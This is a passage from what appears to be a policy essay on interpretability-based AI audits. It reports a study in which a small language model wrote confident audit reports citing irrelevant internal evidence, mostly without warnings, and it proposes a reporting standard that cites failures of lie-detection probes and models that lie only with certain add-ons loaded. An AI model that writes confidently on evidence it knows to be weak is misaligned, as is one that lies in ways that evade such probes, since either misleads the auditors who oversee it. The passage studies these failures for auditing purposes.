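With evidence from the wrong case, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 on both correctness and misuse. The average misuse score was 5.00, the worst possible, so 39 is simply the number of reports that were mostly correct. This isn't surprising, because the model could still read the passage. But only 3 of the 39 reports included a warning that their evidence was weak, which should worry an auditor. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusions sounded right would have missed the misuse.

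The model seems to have cited internal evidence because it was readable. It cited 93% of the sparse-autoencoder entries when they came from the right case and 96% when they came from the wrong one, but only about 3% of the steering results from the right case. The number of citations didn't indicate quality either, since reports averaged 10.1 citations with the right internal evidence and 9.7 with the wrong evidence.

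Yoo also used activation patching to look for places in Gemma that affected its answers to simple questions about the passages' subject matter. For questions about how binding a rule was, patching the last token at layer 7 restored about 20% of the model's lost preference for the correct answer. The effect disappeared when Yoo changed the style of the prompt, and no patch worked reliably for questions about who had authority. The reports nevertheless cited broad labels such as "transparency" and "accountability" as if they explained what a passage meant.

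The study shows that a small language model can write a plausible audit report that cites irrelevant internal evidence. It doesn't test whether a human auditor or a stronger model would make the same mistake. It also reveals little about audits of a model's own behaviour, where no passage contains the right answer and internal evidence may matter more. Yoo used only one model to write the reports and didn't measure how accurate the interpretability tools were, so inaccurate evidence may explain some of the misuse.

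An auditor can still use this method when a language model helps write the report, by running the model again with internal readings from another case. If the second report is worded just as confidently, that confidence did not depend on what the readings meant.

### What a reporting standard should require

A useful standard would require auditors to report details that have already caused trouble when researchers overlooked them:

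| Item in the report | Documented failure |
|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint and any add-ons | Some models that Al Zami and colleagues studied told certain lies only with an add-on loaded |
| Token IDs of the replies studied | Regenerated replies can differ when the hardware or batch size changes |
| Software versions and processing options | A change in *transformers* 4.54 made old scripts read or edit the wrong numbers without an error |
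| Layer and token positions | Moving one probe to another layer nearly reversed its ranking of lies and honest replies |
| Comparison with the deployed model | Switching software sent most tokens to a different expert in at least one layer |
| Controls for wording | A lie detector could score well just by recognising denials |
| Error rates on unfamiliar cases | Lie-detection probes did much worse on new kinds of lie, as Goyal and colleagues found |
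| Share of reasonable analyses that agree | No statement in Mahale's main test had the support of even half the analyses |
| The reading behind each claim, and a test with readings from another case | Mostly correct reports in Yoo's study cited irrelevant readings, usually without a warning |
| Access requested, granted and refused | Investigators of the Hugging Face breach could not query the model involved |
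| Conditions under which the result lapses | TransformerLens's developers explained a fault in its handling of token positions only in a commit message |

Developers may want to keep some of these items secret, such as the layer a probe reads. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The layer and hook point would then stay in the full version, for use by a second auditor with the right access.

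The EU could introduce such a standard under existing law. Article 92 requires the European Commission to adopt detailed rules for its evaluations of general-purpose models, including how it selects and involves independent experts. Those rules could specify what the experts must record when they rely on a model's activations.
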